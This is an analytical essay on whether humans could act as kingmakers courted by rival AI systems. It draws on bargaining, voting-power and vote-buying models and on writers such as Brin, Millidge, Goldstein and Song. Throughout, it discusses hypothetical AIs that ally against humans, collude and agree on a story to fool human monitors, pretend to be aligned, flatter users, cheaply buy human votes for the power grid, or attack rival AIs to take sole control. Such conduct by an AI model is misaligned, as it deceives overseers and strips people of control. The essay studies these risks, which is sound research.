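# Humans as kingmakers courted by competing AI systems

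## Why might rival AI systems court human support?

A kingmaker is a party that is too weak to win a contest itself but whose support decides who does, such as a small party choosing between two large ones in a hung parliament. Some people who write about advanced AI think humanity could end up in a similar position. If AI systems become better than people at nearly everything, nobody may be able to control them directly. But if there are several systems with different goals, each might still prefer to have people on its side, and people might keep some influence by choosing which to back. Much of the older writing on AI risk left out this possibility because it assumed that one system would end up in charge of everything, and a system with no rivals has no reason to compete for anyone's support.

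Suppose two equally strong AI systems, A and B, each want the same land, chips and electricity for their own projects. People still own the data centres, issue the permits for new power stations and buy most of what A and B sell. If each AI has a strength of 10 and everything people control has a strength of 1, people would lose badly to either AI, but A and the people together would have 11, enough to beat B. A therefore has a reason to offer people something for their support, and B has a reason to offer more. If A's strength rose to 12, A would win even if people sided with B, so the bidding would stop, although people would own exactly what they owned before.

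Leverage is what a party can obtain from others by giving or withholding something they need. With A and B both at 10, people are pivotal because their joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one. What they control is then a decisive input, a resource whose loss would change which AI succeeds. A world with several AI systems or powers of comparable strength, none dominant, is multipolar. The term comes from international relations. According to the EA Forum's wiki (2021), it strictly means more than two centres of power in that field, though people also use it for any world with more than one. The looser sense fits better here because people can be kingmakers even when there are only two rivals.

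### Which rivals?

"Rival AI systems" can mean any AI systems, or the companies behind them, whose aims conflict enough that one's success sets another back, so the term covers very different rivals.

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are commercial rivals. They need customers, staff, investors and building permits, and they already court people for these with prices, advertising and lobbying. People also have established ways to make a company keep its promises, because the company can be found, its money can be seized and its managers can be imprisoned.

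Deployed models and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) are the products these companies run today. They compete in that users choose between them and developers train them on people's ratings. If users rate flattery highly, developers who train on those ratings will tend to get flattering chatbots, whether or not the chatbots want to win. A chatbot owns nothing and can't sign contracts, so people can rely on its promises only as far as its developer will honor them.

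In the made-up case, A and B stand for possible future AIs with goals of their own. Such an AI would hold resources, make plans and pursue aims that nobody may have chosen for it. It counts as misaligned if it pursues goals its users or developers do not want. Most of the essays about humans as kingmakers are about such AIs, but most of the evidence anyone can collect is about companies and present-day models, and it doesn't always apply to future AIs. If a court makes Google honour a contract, that shows courts can enforce contracts against a powerful company, but it is weak evidence about how an AI would behave once courts could no longer enforce rulings against it.

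### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the hopeful argument needs all of the following.

1. The rivals are comparably strong, and their aims really do conflict.
2. Humans hold something that tips the contest between them.
3. No rival can get that thing more cheaply by force, by deceit or by building a substitute.
4. Humans can judge the rivals, choose between them and withdraw their support.
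5. The rivals keep the promises they make to humans.

If all the premises on the list hold, A and B bid against each other for human support, and people gain something lasting. But any of the premises can fail on its own, and each failure creates a different problem for people.

Two rival AI systems might dislike each other and still prefer splitting land and electricity to fighting over them, in which case neither would need humans as kingmakers. Thane Ruthenis argues for this in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, on the ground that powerful rivals can negotiate with each other faster and better than with anyone weaker. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or more.) The argument that rival systems would court human support therefore depends partly on whether they would deal with each other instead.

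The premise about tipping the contest requires human support to affect which system wins. Human customers might be very valuable to both A and B without doing so. Testing the premise requires knowing how much bargaining power a weak third party gets from being pivotal, and how long AI systems will keep needing human workers and buyers.

A's alternatives also limit what people can demand for their support. If seizing the data centres, tricking their owners or building its own would be easier than meeting people's demands, A has no reason to meet them. The need for human workers and buyers matters again here, because it indicates how soon substitutes will arrive. How long votes, consent and refusal keep their force also matters, as does the record of what happened to weaker peoples and states when rival powers courted them.

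Choosing between rival AI systems could be hard for people, because the systems may understand their own offers much better than people do. Some evidence on this comes from experiments with today's models that test whether people gain when AI systems compete for their approval. People can also act as kingmakers only if enough of them act together. In the hypothetical case, if half of them back A and half back B, the score is 10.5 to 10.5 and the human contribution cancels out.

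The last premise concerns the AIs' promises. If A wins with human help and becomes stronger than B and the people combined, it may have little reason to keep its promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a party that will grow stronger can't bind itself now to keep a promise later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard bargaining model of war to humans and AIs, and argues that commitment problems are especially likely between them. He also expects information failures, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to see how it reaches its decisions. That difficulty also weakens the premise about judging. The premise about promises depends on whether humans can turn temporary leverage into lasting protection.

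### How long would the rivals stay level?

Everything in the made-up case depended on A being at 10 rather than 12. So it matters a good deal whether powerful AIs would stay closely matched, and for how long.

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of this. One AI gets going first and another follows after a lag. The leader can prepare an attack, by which they mean any action that permanently disables a rival with no defence in place. The follower can prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

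attack time < lag time + defence time.

The follower therefore has to make up for its late start as well as build its defence. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, the leader almost certainly ends up alone. With a lag of 15, an attack that takes 30 and a defence that takes 3, the chance that the leader ends up alone is about 0.3%. Both results allow for some random variation in the times. The paper argues provisionally that the unfriendly conditions are more likely, partly because attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides have invested little. It then adds more AIs and makes each unsure whether it is the leader. Both changes make defending more attractive than attacking, and so make a world of several AIs more likely.

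Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that a leader can turn a small head start into an unbeatable one only if it can double its abilities in much less time than its lead over the next competitor. Training a successor model now commonly takes three to six months, so a leader two months ahead could not finish even one round before the others caught up. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. Millidge therefore leans weakly against expecting a runaway leader, but notes that an AI able to learn as it goes, without retraining from scratch, might improve much faster.

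In that essay, Millidge considers several ways an AI might defeat its competitors, including winning political power and using it to ban them. Millidge concludes that this would be too slow in most races, because influence takes time to build and elections are held only every few years, while competitors may be only months apart. A cyberattack on the other laboratories would be quicker. If that is right, courting human voters makes sense for an AI only in a long contest, so the hopeful argument depends on the rivals staying close for years.

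### Refusing to do business

Some versions of the argument emphasize what people can withhold. The physicist and novelist David Brin makes one such argument in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argues that preaching and written codes did little to restrain powerful humans, and that societies restrained them, imperfectly, by setting elites against each other under rules, as lawyers are in court and companies are in a market. He wants to do the same with AIs because he thinks that soon only an AI will be quick enough to catch another AI cheating.

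Rival AIs can't hold each other to account unless each one can be identified. Brin complains that people picture AI as the tool of a few giant institutions, as software that copies itself everywhere, or as one all-powerful machine, and that none of these leaves room for such rivals. He proposes that every highly capable AI should have a registered identity, anchored in a specific piece of computer hardware that he calls a Soul Kernel. Most of the AI's work could happen elsewhere. A customer or another AI could check the kernel, like a driving licence, before dealing with its owner. Weaker systems would need a stronger, registered one to vouch for them. People, institutions and friendly AIs would refuse to do business with an AI that failed the check, and Brin thinks such a boycott could spread much faster than a parliament can legislate.

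The registered AIs then compete for rewards they can use, such as memory, processing power or access to physical resources. They would earn these mainly by exposing one another's misdeeds. The blog post *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) adds a rule to keep any one AI from outgrowing the rest. An AI that gets bigger and behaves well may reproduce by splitting into smaller entities that can go on competing fairly.

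Of all the versions, this one comes closest to a working design, and it fairly clearly depends on three conditions. People have to control the memory and the processors, or they have nothing to offer as a reward. The AIs have to be of similar strength, which Brin explicitly asks for. They also have to prefer the reward for informing to whatever they could gain by keeping quiet together. The system has little protection against collusion, where supposed rivals cooperate at the expense of the people they were meant to compete for and all agree on a story.

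Brin expects his method to keep working after human regulators can no longer follow what AIs do, because the AIs keeping watch are as clever as the ones they monitor. But the humans who hand out processors as rewards would still have to decide which accusations are true. If A accuses B of sabotage and B says A forged the evidence, they must pick one, perhaps with no idea how the sabotage was supposed to work. Juries manage something like this when expert witnesses contradict each other, but whether they could do it with witnesses far cleverer than any human expert is an open question. Brin expects some AI to cheat, and writes near the end of the WIRED essay, "I don't know that it will work."

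Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast on AI, also relies on the power to exclude, but his argument doesn't depend on informers. He argues that when the first very capable AIs arrive, people will own nearly everything, including the computers, the capital, the factories, and the money to buy what AIs produce. Human labour will also matter, since the early systems will still struggle with physical work. He pictures thousands of firms, each part human and part AI, growing quickly under existing law. An AI company could in principle build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster if it leased a car factory and signed a power contract. He concludes that AIs that accept human law and taxes will outgrow those that leave, provided the law isn't too burdensome.

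Suppose an AI firm grows by reinvesting its returns, at rate *g* with access to human assets and at rate *h* without them, and human law takes a share *t* of those returns. The firm grows faster by staying under human law as long as (1 − *t*)*g* > *h*, so people can take any share below 1 − *h*/*g*. If access to human assets doubles the growth rate, they can take up to half. If access adds only a tenth, they can take about 9%. Patel compares the arrangement to working taxpayers supporting the retired, and estimates that an American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20% of it for this purpose, without any special love for retired people, because the alternatives are worse. Under the formula above, a 20% levy on AIs would last only while access to human assets made them grow more than a quarter faster than they would alone.

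The argument depends on the ratio of *h* to *g*, and on how quickly it climbs towards 1 as AIs build their own factories. Patel's claim about starting assets looks right initially, but it doesn't rule out the ratio climbing later. He also wants AIs to have a stake in the legal order, with contracts that people honour, which raises the separate question of whether property rights for AIs would also protect human property. People are kingmakers here only indirectly. They set the terms on which anyone may use their assets, without choosing between A and B, and competition puts any AI that refuses those terms at a disadvantage.

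### Allies among the AIs

Other arguments rely on the chance that some of the AIs will be friendly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the number of superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) matters mainly because several are less likely than one to leave humans with no power at all. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, people are safe with a probability of about 10%. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity's prospects are better with a minority of powerful advocates than with a single 10% chance of safety.

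If each AI has a 10% chance of being friendly, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is friendly is 19% with two AIs and 88% with twenty. But independence is doubtful if their developers all use similar methods and data. If all twenty share the same flaw, they are no safer than one. An ally also has to be strong enough to matter, and two friendly AIs among twenty equally powerful ones hold only a tenth of the power. The paper itself says that people survive only if a "critical mass" is aligned.

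A friendly AI doesn't have to be courted or paid, so kingmaking becomes relevant only with their second reason, which they cover in a couple of sentences. They suggest that even if most of the AIs are unfriendly, humanity might still have influence as a member of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But they also see a danger that the AIs could fight a long, useless war and humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty". They don't estimate how likely such a war is, and they call their preference for several AIs tentative.

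The draft's model of conflict also creates a difficulty for its coalition argument. The model assumes that AIs will not settle their differences by bargaining, because a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions to a stronger one that would still gain by attacking after receiving them. The same reasoning applies, if anything more forcefully, when humans are the weaker party. The draft does allow that large gains from trade might give the stronger party a reason to keep its word. A human place in the coalition would have to rest on that exception, and therefore on whether people have anything worth trading for.

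Someone replying to Ruthenis's essay thinks friendly AIs would play a larger part, and that the essay attacked a weak version of the hopeful view by assuming every AI is completely misaligned. In the replier's view, selfish AIs with different arbitrary goals have nothing in common, but partly aligned AIs share some regard for humans. That gives them a natural point to rally around, which game theorists call a Schelling point (an option people settle on without discussion because it stands out). The selfish AIs might band together in response, but only out of necessity, and their coalition would be liable to fall apart after a victory. The replier compares this to the Second World War, in which the democracies gathered around a shared principle while the Axis powers had little more than common enemies to hold them together.

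In response, under *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis conceded that the essay had not addressed the strongest argument of its kind, but maintained that plenty of people believe the weaker one. The stronger argument, which relies on partly aligned AIs, seems better than the idea of playing wholly hostile AIs off against each other, partly because it requires less cunning from humans. However, the AIs must be able to tell which of the others are partly aligned, even though a selfish AI has every reason to pretend to be. They must also care about the same people. An AI devoted to its owner's shareholders and another devoted to a national government both care about humans in some sense, but they might be bitter enemies.

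Millidge worries that competition erodes alignment. An AI that spends part of its effort on helping people will expand more slowly than one that spends all of it on expansion, so the helpful AIs either become less helpful or lose ground. Human support could in principle make up the difference. If people give friendly AIs their custom, permits and data centres, and refuse them to the others, friendliness is an advantage as long as this support speeds an AI's expansion more than helping people slows it. The coalition argument and the kingmaker argument depend on each other here, because people can steer the contest towards friendly AIs only while they still hold something that affects who wins.

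### Survival without influence

Yooin Song, an independent researcher in Seoul, does not assume that people have anything rival AIs could use to win. In *The Many Kings Problem*, a working paper released on 19 May 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, Song assumes that the AIs are better than humans at everything and asks only whether they could ever agree on what to do about humans. Song argues that they could not, and that people will survive because of this disagreement.

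Song's argument rests on "legitimacy closure", an order's ability to end disputes about its own foundations: where authority comes from, who may suspend the rules, whose reading of them is right, and who has the last word. Legitimacy here means wide acceptance that someone has the right to rule or decide, so that others comply without being forced. In Song's view, greater intelligence helps an AI carry out rules but doesn't settle who makes them. It may even make such disputes harder to settle, since cleverer parties produce cleverer arguments for their own side. The AIs would not persuade each other either, because competition favours factions that refuse to revise their basic commitments. Such factions hold together better and bargain harder than those open to persuasion.

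Song supports this with a result by Christian List and Philip Pettit about combining judgments. Suppose three AIs vote on whether the human power grid is necessary for their survival, whether necessity justifies seizing things, and whether to seize the grid. Each AI favours seizing the grid only if it accepts both of the other claims. The first votes yes on all three. The second agrees that the grid is necessary but denies that necessity justifies seizure. The third accepts the principle but thinks the grid is unnecessary. By two to one, the AIs accept both claims but vote against seizing the grid, so the group's judgments are inconsistent even though each AI's are consistent. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that meets a few reasonable-looking conditions can always avoid such inconsistency.

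The theorem is valid, but it doesn't support Song's conclusion. Groups often avoid the problem by relaxing one of the conditions, for example by voting only on the final question or letting one member decide certain cases. Parliaments whose members disagree about the foundations of politics still pass budgets. More seriously, Song writes as if disposing of humans would require near unanimity among the AIs. A single faction that wanted the grid and could take it would succeed unless the others stopped it, and they would need some reason to defend people.

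In *The Many Kings Problem*, Song suggests that AIs that cannot settle their own disputes may find it easier to keep an outside referee than to go on arguing, and that humans could be that referee. Humans founded the whole arrangement, which is a credential no AI can manufacture. Song thinks this would work best for slow questions, such as where authority comes from or who has the last word, and worst in emergencies that must be resolved at machine speed. Some factions might respect humans as founders and judges, others might keep them for the sort of reason that people conserve rare species, and others might see no use in them.

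Even if all of that is right, it shows that people would survive, but not that they would have influence. A kingmaker decides who wins, while Song's humans remain only because the AIs haven't managed to decide against them. Song acknowledges that people can help keep their role as referees worth having, but that the outcome depends on politics among the AIs, and that human strategy cannot reverse it if those AIs conclude they don't need a referee.

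The disagreement could also end if one faction grew strong enough to make the others comply, or if it absorbed them. AI developers can merge models or train one to imitate another with far less effort than empires once needed to assimilate their subjects. Song therefore thinks a lasting balance between several AI powers is likely only if the computers and the research are spread among many independent owners. According to the paper, a few large firms with overlapping infrastructure do most of the work at the frontier, and Song concludes that present conditions do not favour the balance on which human survival is supposed to depend.

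## How much bargaining power does a weak third party have?

If people do hold something that could settle a contest between A and B, the hypothetical future AIs, what they could get for it depends on the kind of contest. In a vote, the side that reaches a fixed threshold takes everything, and support beyond the threshold is worth nothing. In a war or a market, extra support usually just improves a side's chances. A weak third party can do well in both kinds of contest, but it loses its power very differently in each.

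### Counting the orderings

For votes there is a standard measure, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Imagine the members of a committee joining a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the coalition up to the quota, the number needed to win. A member's power on the Shapley–Shubik index is

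orderings in which the member is pivotal ÷ all possible orderings.

In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, the political scientist William Riker explained a member's power as its chance of completing a coalition just big enough to win.

Suppose A and B each have a strength of 45, people have a strength of 10, and the quota is 51. (All the strengths, prizes and prices for A, B and people in this section are made up for illustration.) The three parties can arrive in six orders. If A comes first and people second, people raise the total from 45 to 55, past the quota, so they are pivotal. The same happens if B comes first and people second. In the other four orders, A is pivotal twice and B is pivotal twice. So people have a power of 1/3, the same as each AI, though each AI is four and a half times as strong.

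If some strength shifts from B to A, making the split 49 against 41, people still have 1/3 of the power, because they and B together have exactly the 51 needed to win. At 50 against 40, they and B fall short, so only A can win with people's help, and people's power drops to 1/6. At 51 against 39, A can win alone and people have no power.

The table gives people's power in several such cases. They have a strength of 10 throughout, and the quota stays at 51.

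| Strength of the AIs | People's power |
|---|---|
| Two, at 45 and 45 | 1/3 |
| Two, at 50 and 40 | 1/6 |
| Two, at 51 and 39 | 0 |
| Three, at 30 each | 0 |
| Four, at 22.5 each | 1/5 |
| Five, at 18 each | 0 |
| Six, at 15 each | 1/7 |

With three AIs at 30 each, any two have 60 and don't need people, while one AI with human support has only 40. People therefore have no power as kingmakers, even though no single AI dominates. With four AIs, two have 45 and human support takes them to 55, so people are pivotal whenever they join third out of the five parties. With five AIs, people lose that power again. More rivals therefore doesn't necessarily mean more influence for people. They have influence only when some group of AIs falls short of the winning threshold by no more than people can add.

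Luxembourg was in this position in the early European Community. According to *Voting power*, a post on a mathematics blog, decisions there needed 12 votes, Luxembourg had one, and every other member had an even number. Luxembourg could have changed the outcome only if the others had reached exactly 11, which even numbers can't add up to, so its vote gave it no power. If another state had joined with a single vote, both would have had some power, because together they could have raised a total of 10 votes to 12.

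In a footnote to *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik point out that when there are two equal large holders, the small holders have more power per share than the large ones. They add that this suggests the situation is "highly unstable". This may be because each large holder is close to a majority. If A and B have 45 points each, A needs only six more to win outright, and it could get them by buying out some of the people or by taking them from B. B is in the same position, so both AIs have a strong reason to upset the balance that makes people valuable.

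The index treats every ordering as equally likely, so A is as likely to team up with B as with people. If A and B would never work together, every winning coalition would include people, and 1/3 would understate people's bargaining power. The figure is far too high if A and B find it much easier to talk to each other than to people.

### When support shifts the odds

Most contests between powerful AIs probably wouldn't have a quota. Suppose instead that A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 to each, and that human backing raises an AI's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The backing is then worth 20 to either AI, which is 20 percentage points times the prize. If it only raised the chance from 49.5% to 50.5%, it would be worth 1.

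To see where such figures might come from, assume that each side's chance equals its share of the total strength. If people with strength *h* back A, A's chance is (*a* + *h*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *h*). If they back B, A's chance is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *h*). The difference between the two, multiplied by the prize, is what people have to sell:

value of human backing = prize × *h* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *h*).

With AIs at 45 and 45 and people at 10, this comes to 10. With the AIs at 51 and 39 it is still 10, although in the vote that shift left people with no leverage. Under this formula, people's leverage depends on their share of the total, and the balance between A and B doesn't matter.

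That is better for people, but only up to a point. In the opening example, A and B each had a strength of 10 and people had 1. Human backing would be worth about 4.8 in that case, and about 4.3 if A's strength rose to 12. But if both AIs doubled in strength every year while people's strength stayed at 1, that value would halve each year, from 4.8 to 2.4 to 1.2. People's leverage would shrink gradually rather than disappear suddenly, so they might not notice they were losing it.

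Real contests may well fall between the two models. If a small lead in strength gives a large lead in the odds of winning, it matters again how evenly matched the AIs are. Uncertainty about strength has the opposite effect. If A can't tell whether its strength is 49 or 52, it may make concessions for human support it turns out not to need, so even a contest with a sharp threshold can look to the bidders like one where the odds change gradually with strength.

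### Two bidders and one seller

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100, and human backing raises an AI's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. That backing is worth 20 to either AI, but people don't automatically get that much. If they act as a single seller and would lose 2 by taking sides, perhaps because the other AI would stop trading with them, the least they would accept is 2. A offers 3, B offers 4, and the bidding continues until it gets close to 20. At 20, the AI that wins the bidding expects 60 − 20 = 40, and the AI that loses it pays nothing and also expects 40. Above 20, each would rather let the other have the humans' backing.

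How much the humans can get depends on what their backing is worth to the less eager bidder. If the prize were worth only 60 to B, human backing would be worth 12 to B, and A could win it by offering slightly more than 12.

However, the prize is worth 100 in total whichever side people take, so whatever A and B pay for human backing comes out of what they would otherwise share. After a full bidding war, they expect a combined 80. If B agreed to stay out, A could buy human backing for just over 2, the seller's minimum, and give B part of the saving. They would do better still if neither bought it, because each would then have an even chance of winning and expect 50, while people would get nothing.

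A kingmaker's support is valuable only while A and B are competing, whereas workers help to produce things and would still be useful if A and B merged. Still, A and B would each be tempted to break an agreement not to bid. If B kept its word, A could secretly pay 2, raise its chances from 50% to 60% and come out 8 ahead. Whether rival AIs could catch each other doing this depends largely on how well they can communicate and check each other's behaviour.

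### A hundred and one sellers

The analysis so far has treated people as one player, but they rarely act as one. Dividing a decision among many people may not protect it, even though a buyer would have to win over a majority instead of one official. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that a group can be far cheaper to buy than an individual.

In his own example, a property developer wants three neighbours to sell a green space, although the sale would leave all of them worse off. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose 101 voters must decide by majority whether to hand the electricity grid to A, and each would lose 1 if the proposal passed. Without an offer from A, they would vote it down. A offers each of them 0.01 for voting yes, plus another 1 if that vote is decisive.

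Whatever a voter expects the other hundred to do, she is better off voting yes:

- If fewer than 50 of them vote yes, the proposal fails whatever she does. Voting yes earns her 0.01.
- If more than 50 vote yes, it passes whatever she does. She loses 1 either way, but voting yes still earns her 0.01.
- If exactly 50 vote yes, she decides the outcome. Voting no leaves her with nothing. Voting yes costs her 1 and pays her 1.01.

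So all 101 vote yes. With a majority that large, nobody's vote is decisive, so A doesn't owe anyone the large payment. A gets the grid for 1.01, while the voters lose 101 between them. It could also make the offer to just 52 voters and spend 0.52. If a single trustee had held the decision and cared about everyone's losses, A would have had to pay at least 101.

The scheme works even if the voters fully understand it, meet to discuss it and all promise to vote no, because each would still do better by breaking the promise. Dal Bó shows that the result holds for a group of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity.

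For the trick to work, A has to see how people voted, and the voters have to believe that it would pay. If exactly 51 voted yes, A would owe each of them 1.01, or about 51.5 in total, so it must at least look able to afford that. In the published version, Dal Bó (2007) names the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. Without it, A would have to offer 1 to each of 51 voters, raising the price from 1.01 to about 51, which is still only about half of what the voters lose. Dal Bó suggests that complicated offers may be hard to communicate quickly and safely in practice. An AI that can talk privately with every voter at once would probably find this easier than a human lobbyist does.

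It is less clear whether anyone buys decisions this way now. Dal Bó offers his result as a possible explanation for why interest groups seem to spend so little on politics compared with what they get out of it. But Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that campaign contributions in the United States are mostly a form of consumption, a way for people to take part in politics, rather than a way to buy policy. If they are right, the small sums don't show that policy is cheap to buy. Dal Bó's model still shows what could go wrong, but American campaign finance doesn't clearly confirm it.

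The problem also doesn't depend on a clever contract. In the earlier contest, human backing moves A's chances from 40% to 60%. If that backing is divided equally among 100 people, each of whom would lose 1 if A won, one person's support raises A's chances by 0.2 percentage points and her own expected loss by only 0.002. If A were the only buyer, it could offer each person slightly more than that, and she would gain by accepting because the harm her choice does to the other 99 isn't part of her own loss. If everyone accepted, A would pay about 0.2 in all, and the group's combined expected loss would rise from 40 to 60.

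### What a second buyer changes

Those examples had only one buyer, A. The hopeful argument assumes at least two, and competition between them should help people. Dal Bó agrees that the nearly free purchase disappears once a second buyer makes offers, but adds that it can survive if entering the bidding costs a rival even a small amount. How much people gain from a second buyer depends on who bids last and when the buyers pay.

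Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, consider buyers who move in turn, with the losing buyer always getting a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. Take 101 voters who don't care which AI wins. A makes its offers first, and B is willing to spend up to 20. If A pays exactly 51 voters, B needs to win back only one of them, so A must offer every one of the 51 at least 20. That comes to 1,020. If A pays all 101, B needs to win back 51, and A can stop it by offering each voter about 0.39, or roughly 40 in total. In general, when A pays *k* voters it must spend

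20 × *k* ÷ (*k* − 50),

which falls as *k* rises. Buying far more votes than a majority can therefore be much cheaper than buying a bare one.

A will pay 40 only if winning is worth that much to A. If it is, all the people get something, and the total is twice what B would have spent. If winning is worth only 20 to each AI, A offers nothing because shutting B out would take too much, and B then buys the votes for almost nothing. Two equally eager bidders drove the price up to 20 in the ordinary auction, but here they leave people with almost nothing because one of them always makes the last offer.

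The political scientist Jeffrey Banks found a counterexample to one of the original propositions. Groseclose and Snyder accepted it in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and restored the proposition by assuming that the winning buyer leaves some members of her coalition unpaid. The arithmetic above doesn't rely on that proposition.

Laboratory evidence supports the broad pattern. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), volunteers played the two lobbies in a seven-member legislature. They bought oversized majorities, and mostly responded as the theory predicts when the prize or the legislators' preferences changed. The theory did worse at predicting the number and size of the bribes, and worse still when both lobbies had to move at the same time. The experiment fixed the legislators' behaviour in advance, so it tested only the buyers,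 not whether real people would sell their votes so readily.

In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) let two parties keep answering each other's offers until neither wants to go on, which removes the advantage of moving last. They compare buying votes up front, where a party pays whether or not it wins the election, with making campaign promises, which it has to honour only if it wins.

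Voters get far more from campaign promises than from up-front vote buying. Suppose winning is worth 30 to A and 20 to B, the 101 voters have no preference of their own, and the smallest possible payment is 0.01. With up-front buying, B can see that A will outbid it and that it would pay for some votes and still lose. B therefore doesn't bid, and A wins for at most 0.51. With campaign promises, B risks nothing by bidding, because a loser never has to deliver. B keeps raising its promises until they reach about 20, and A has to match them.

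The form of payment can change who wins. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two of three voters prefer party X, but party Y values winning more than X does. With campaign promises, X wins and has to promise something only to the less committed of its two supporters. With up-front payments, Y buys two votes at the lowest possible price and wins against the majority's wishes.

If an AI courting people's support promises them a share of its gains after it wins, that promise could be worth far more than cash now, but only if someone can make the winner pay. If people can't rely on such promises, they are left with bids of cash up front, which pay them least.

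The near-zero price may not hold in practice, because it requires each side to have a fairly good idea of how much the other would pay. Dekel and colleagues think their model probably has other equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour) once there is some uncertainty, and in a closely related auction they found one in which the sellers receive significant sums on average. Two evenly matched AIs that can't read each other's intentions might therefore pay quite a lot up front. Even then, the money needn't reach everyone. In the campaign-promise version, it goes to voters near the middle, who are cheapest to win over, and people who strongly prefer either side get nothing. Human bargaining power could easily end up with a few thousand undecided people.

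### Secret ballots and bargaining together

One old remedy is a secret ballot, which stops A from seeing who voted yes, so A can't pay for individual votes or reward the decisive ones. A can still promise money to certain voters if the proposal passes, but then it has to compensate 51 of the 101 in full, which raises the price from about 1 to about 51. In principle A could base its payments on the overall share of yes votes instead, but Dal Bó thinks that would take complicated offers and, in a general election, advertising the bribes in the mass media.

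A secret ballot works less well against a buyer who can reward whole groups. *Pivotal Patronage (2009)*, a conference paper on political favours, looks at districts competing for a prize from the winning party. A vote that is unlikely to decide the election may still help decide which district gets the prize, which gives people a reason to support the party they expect to win. An AI company could do something similar today, without seeing anyone's ballot, by promising a new data centre to whichever region gave it the most support.

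Open voting can be better when the voters represent well-informed people. In *Bribing Voters*, a legislator who expects to lose her seat for voting the wrong way wants compensation for losing it, whether or not her vote was decisive. A voter's conscience has the same effect. If each of the 101 voters needed 0.2 to make up for voting yes, regardless of the result, A would have to pay each of them 0.21 instead of 0.01, and buying all 101 would cost about 21 instead of 1. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless the public pressure on representatives is both strong and well informed. That condition could be hard to meet if the proposal came from an AI that understood it much better than the public did.

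The most powerful protection is for the sellers to make a binding agreement among themselves before any offer arrives. The 101 voters could sign a contract under which anyone who votes yes must pay a large fine to those who vote no. A would then have to cover the fines as well, and the voters could set them high enough to raise the price to whatever the grid is worth to A. If it was worth less than 101 to A, they could refuse to sell, and otherwise they could collect the whole of A's gain. The voters would need enough money to pay the fines and someone able to enforce them. Dal Bó sees political parties as one way legislators have met that need. Trade unions, and governments negotiating for their citizens, can do something similar for other kinds of support.

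A simpler option for a group without money or enforcers is to give itself the right to switch to unanimous voting after hearing an offer. Under unanimity every voter is decisive, so A would have to compensate all 101. A would try to block the switch, and the easier it is to switch, the more this costs. If *M* secret votes are enough to change the rule, A can block the change by compensating 102 − *M* voters. At a price of 1 each, A has to compensate one voter if the switch needs unanimity, 51 if it needs a simple majority, and all 101 if any single voter can force it. In the last case, A can no longer buy the decision for less than it costs the voters.

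But a rule like that gives everyone a veto. Dal Bó points out that real groups disagree about what is good for them, and that members with vetoes would also block many proposals that most people wanted. The problem could be worse for humans dealing with rival AIs, because if every country could veto a deal with A, B would need to win over only one country to stop it.

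## When AI systems compete for human approval, do humans gain?

The bargaining models assume that people know what each offer is worth to them, which is reasonable when the offer is cash. But AI systems mostly compete for people's approval with advice and conversation, and people usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer. Competition could make the AIs more useful, or only better at seeming useful.

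The strongest formal argument that people gain is a theorem about a user who consults several biased AIs. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025, revised February 2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues prove that she can do almost as well as she would with one perfectly aligned AI, provided that the biases roughly cancel out.

### Alice and the Bobs

The user, Alice, has to choose an action without knowing some fact that determines how well it will turn out. She can talk to several AIs, all named Bob, that have information she lacks. Each Bob has preferences about which action she takes, but none has exactly the same preferences as Alice. The strategic players in the paper are mostly meant to be companies, each deploying a model that serves its own interests, though the paper notes that AIs that train other AIs could fill the same role.

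In the paper's main example, a doctor consults AIs that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each AI prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but it also prefers its sponsor's drug. None of them is well aligned with the doctor, but each drug has only one maker, so the AIs' favouritism cancels out if every maker has an AI in the market.

As a made-up example, suppose there are three drugs and three AIs. Each AI's payoff is the quality of the treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one AI gets the extra 0.3, so the average of the three payoffs is the quality plus 0.1. Adding 0.1 to every drug's quality doesn't change their order, so ranking the drugs by average payoff gives the same result as the doctor's own ranking.

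Market alignment is the condition that some weighted average of the competing AIs' goals comes close to the user's own goals. Formally, for every action *a* and every possible state of the world *y*,

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

Here *u* is Alice's payoff and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the payoffs of the *k* Bobs. The weights *w* are nonnegative and add up to 1, and *c* is a constant. The remaining mismatch is at most ε. With all three drug companies present, the weights are 1/3 each, *c* is −0.1 and ε is 0.

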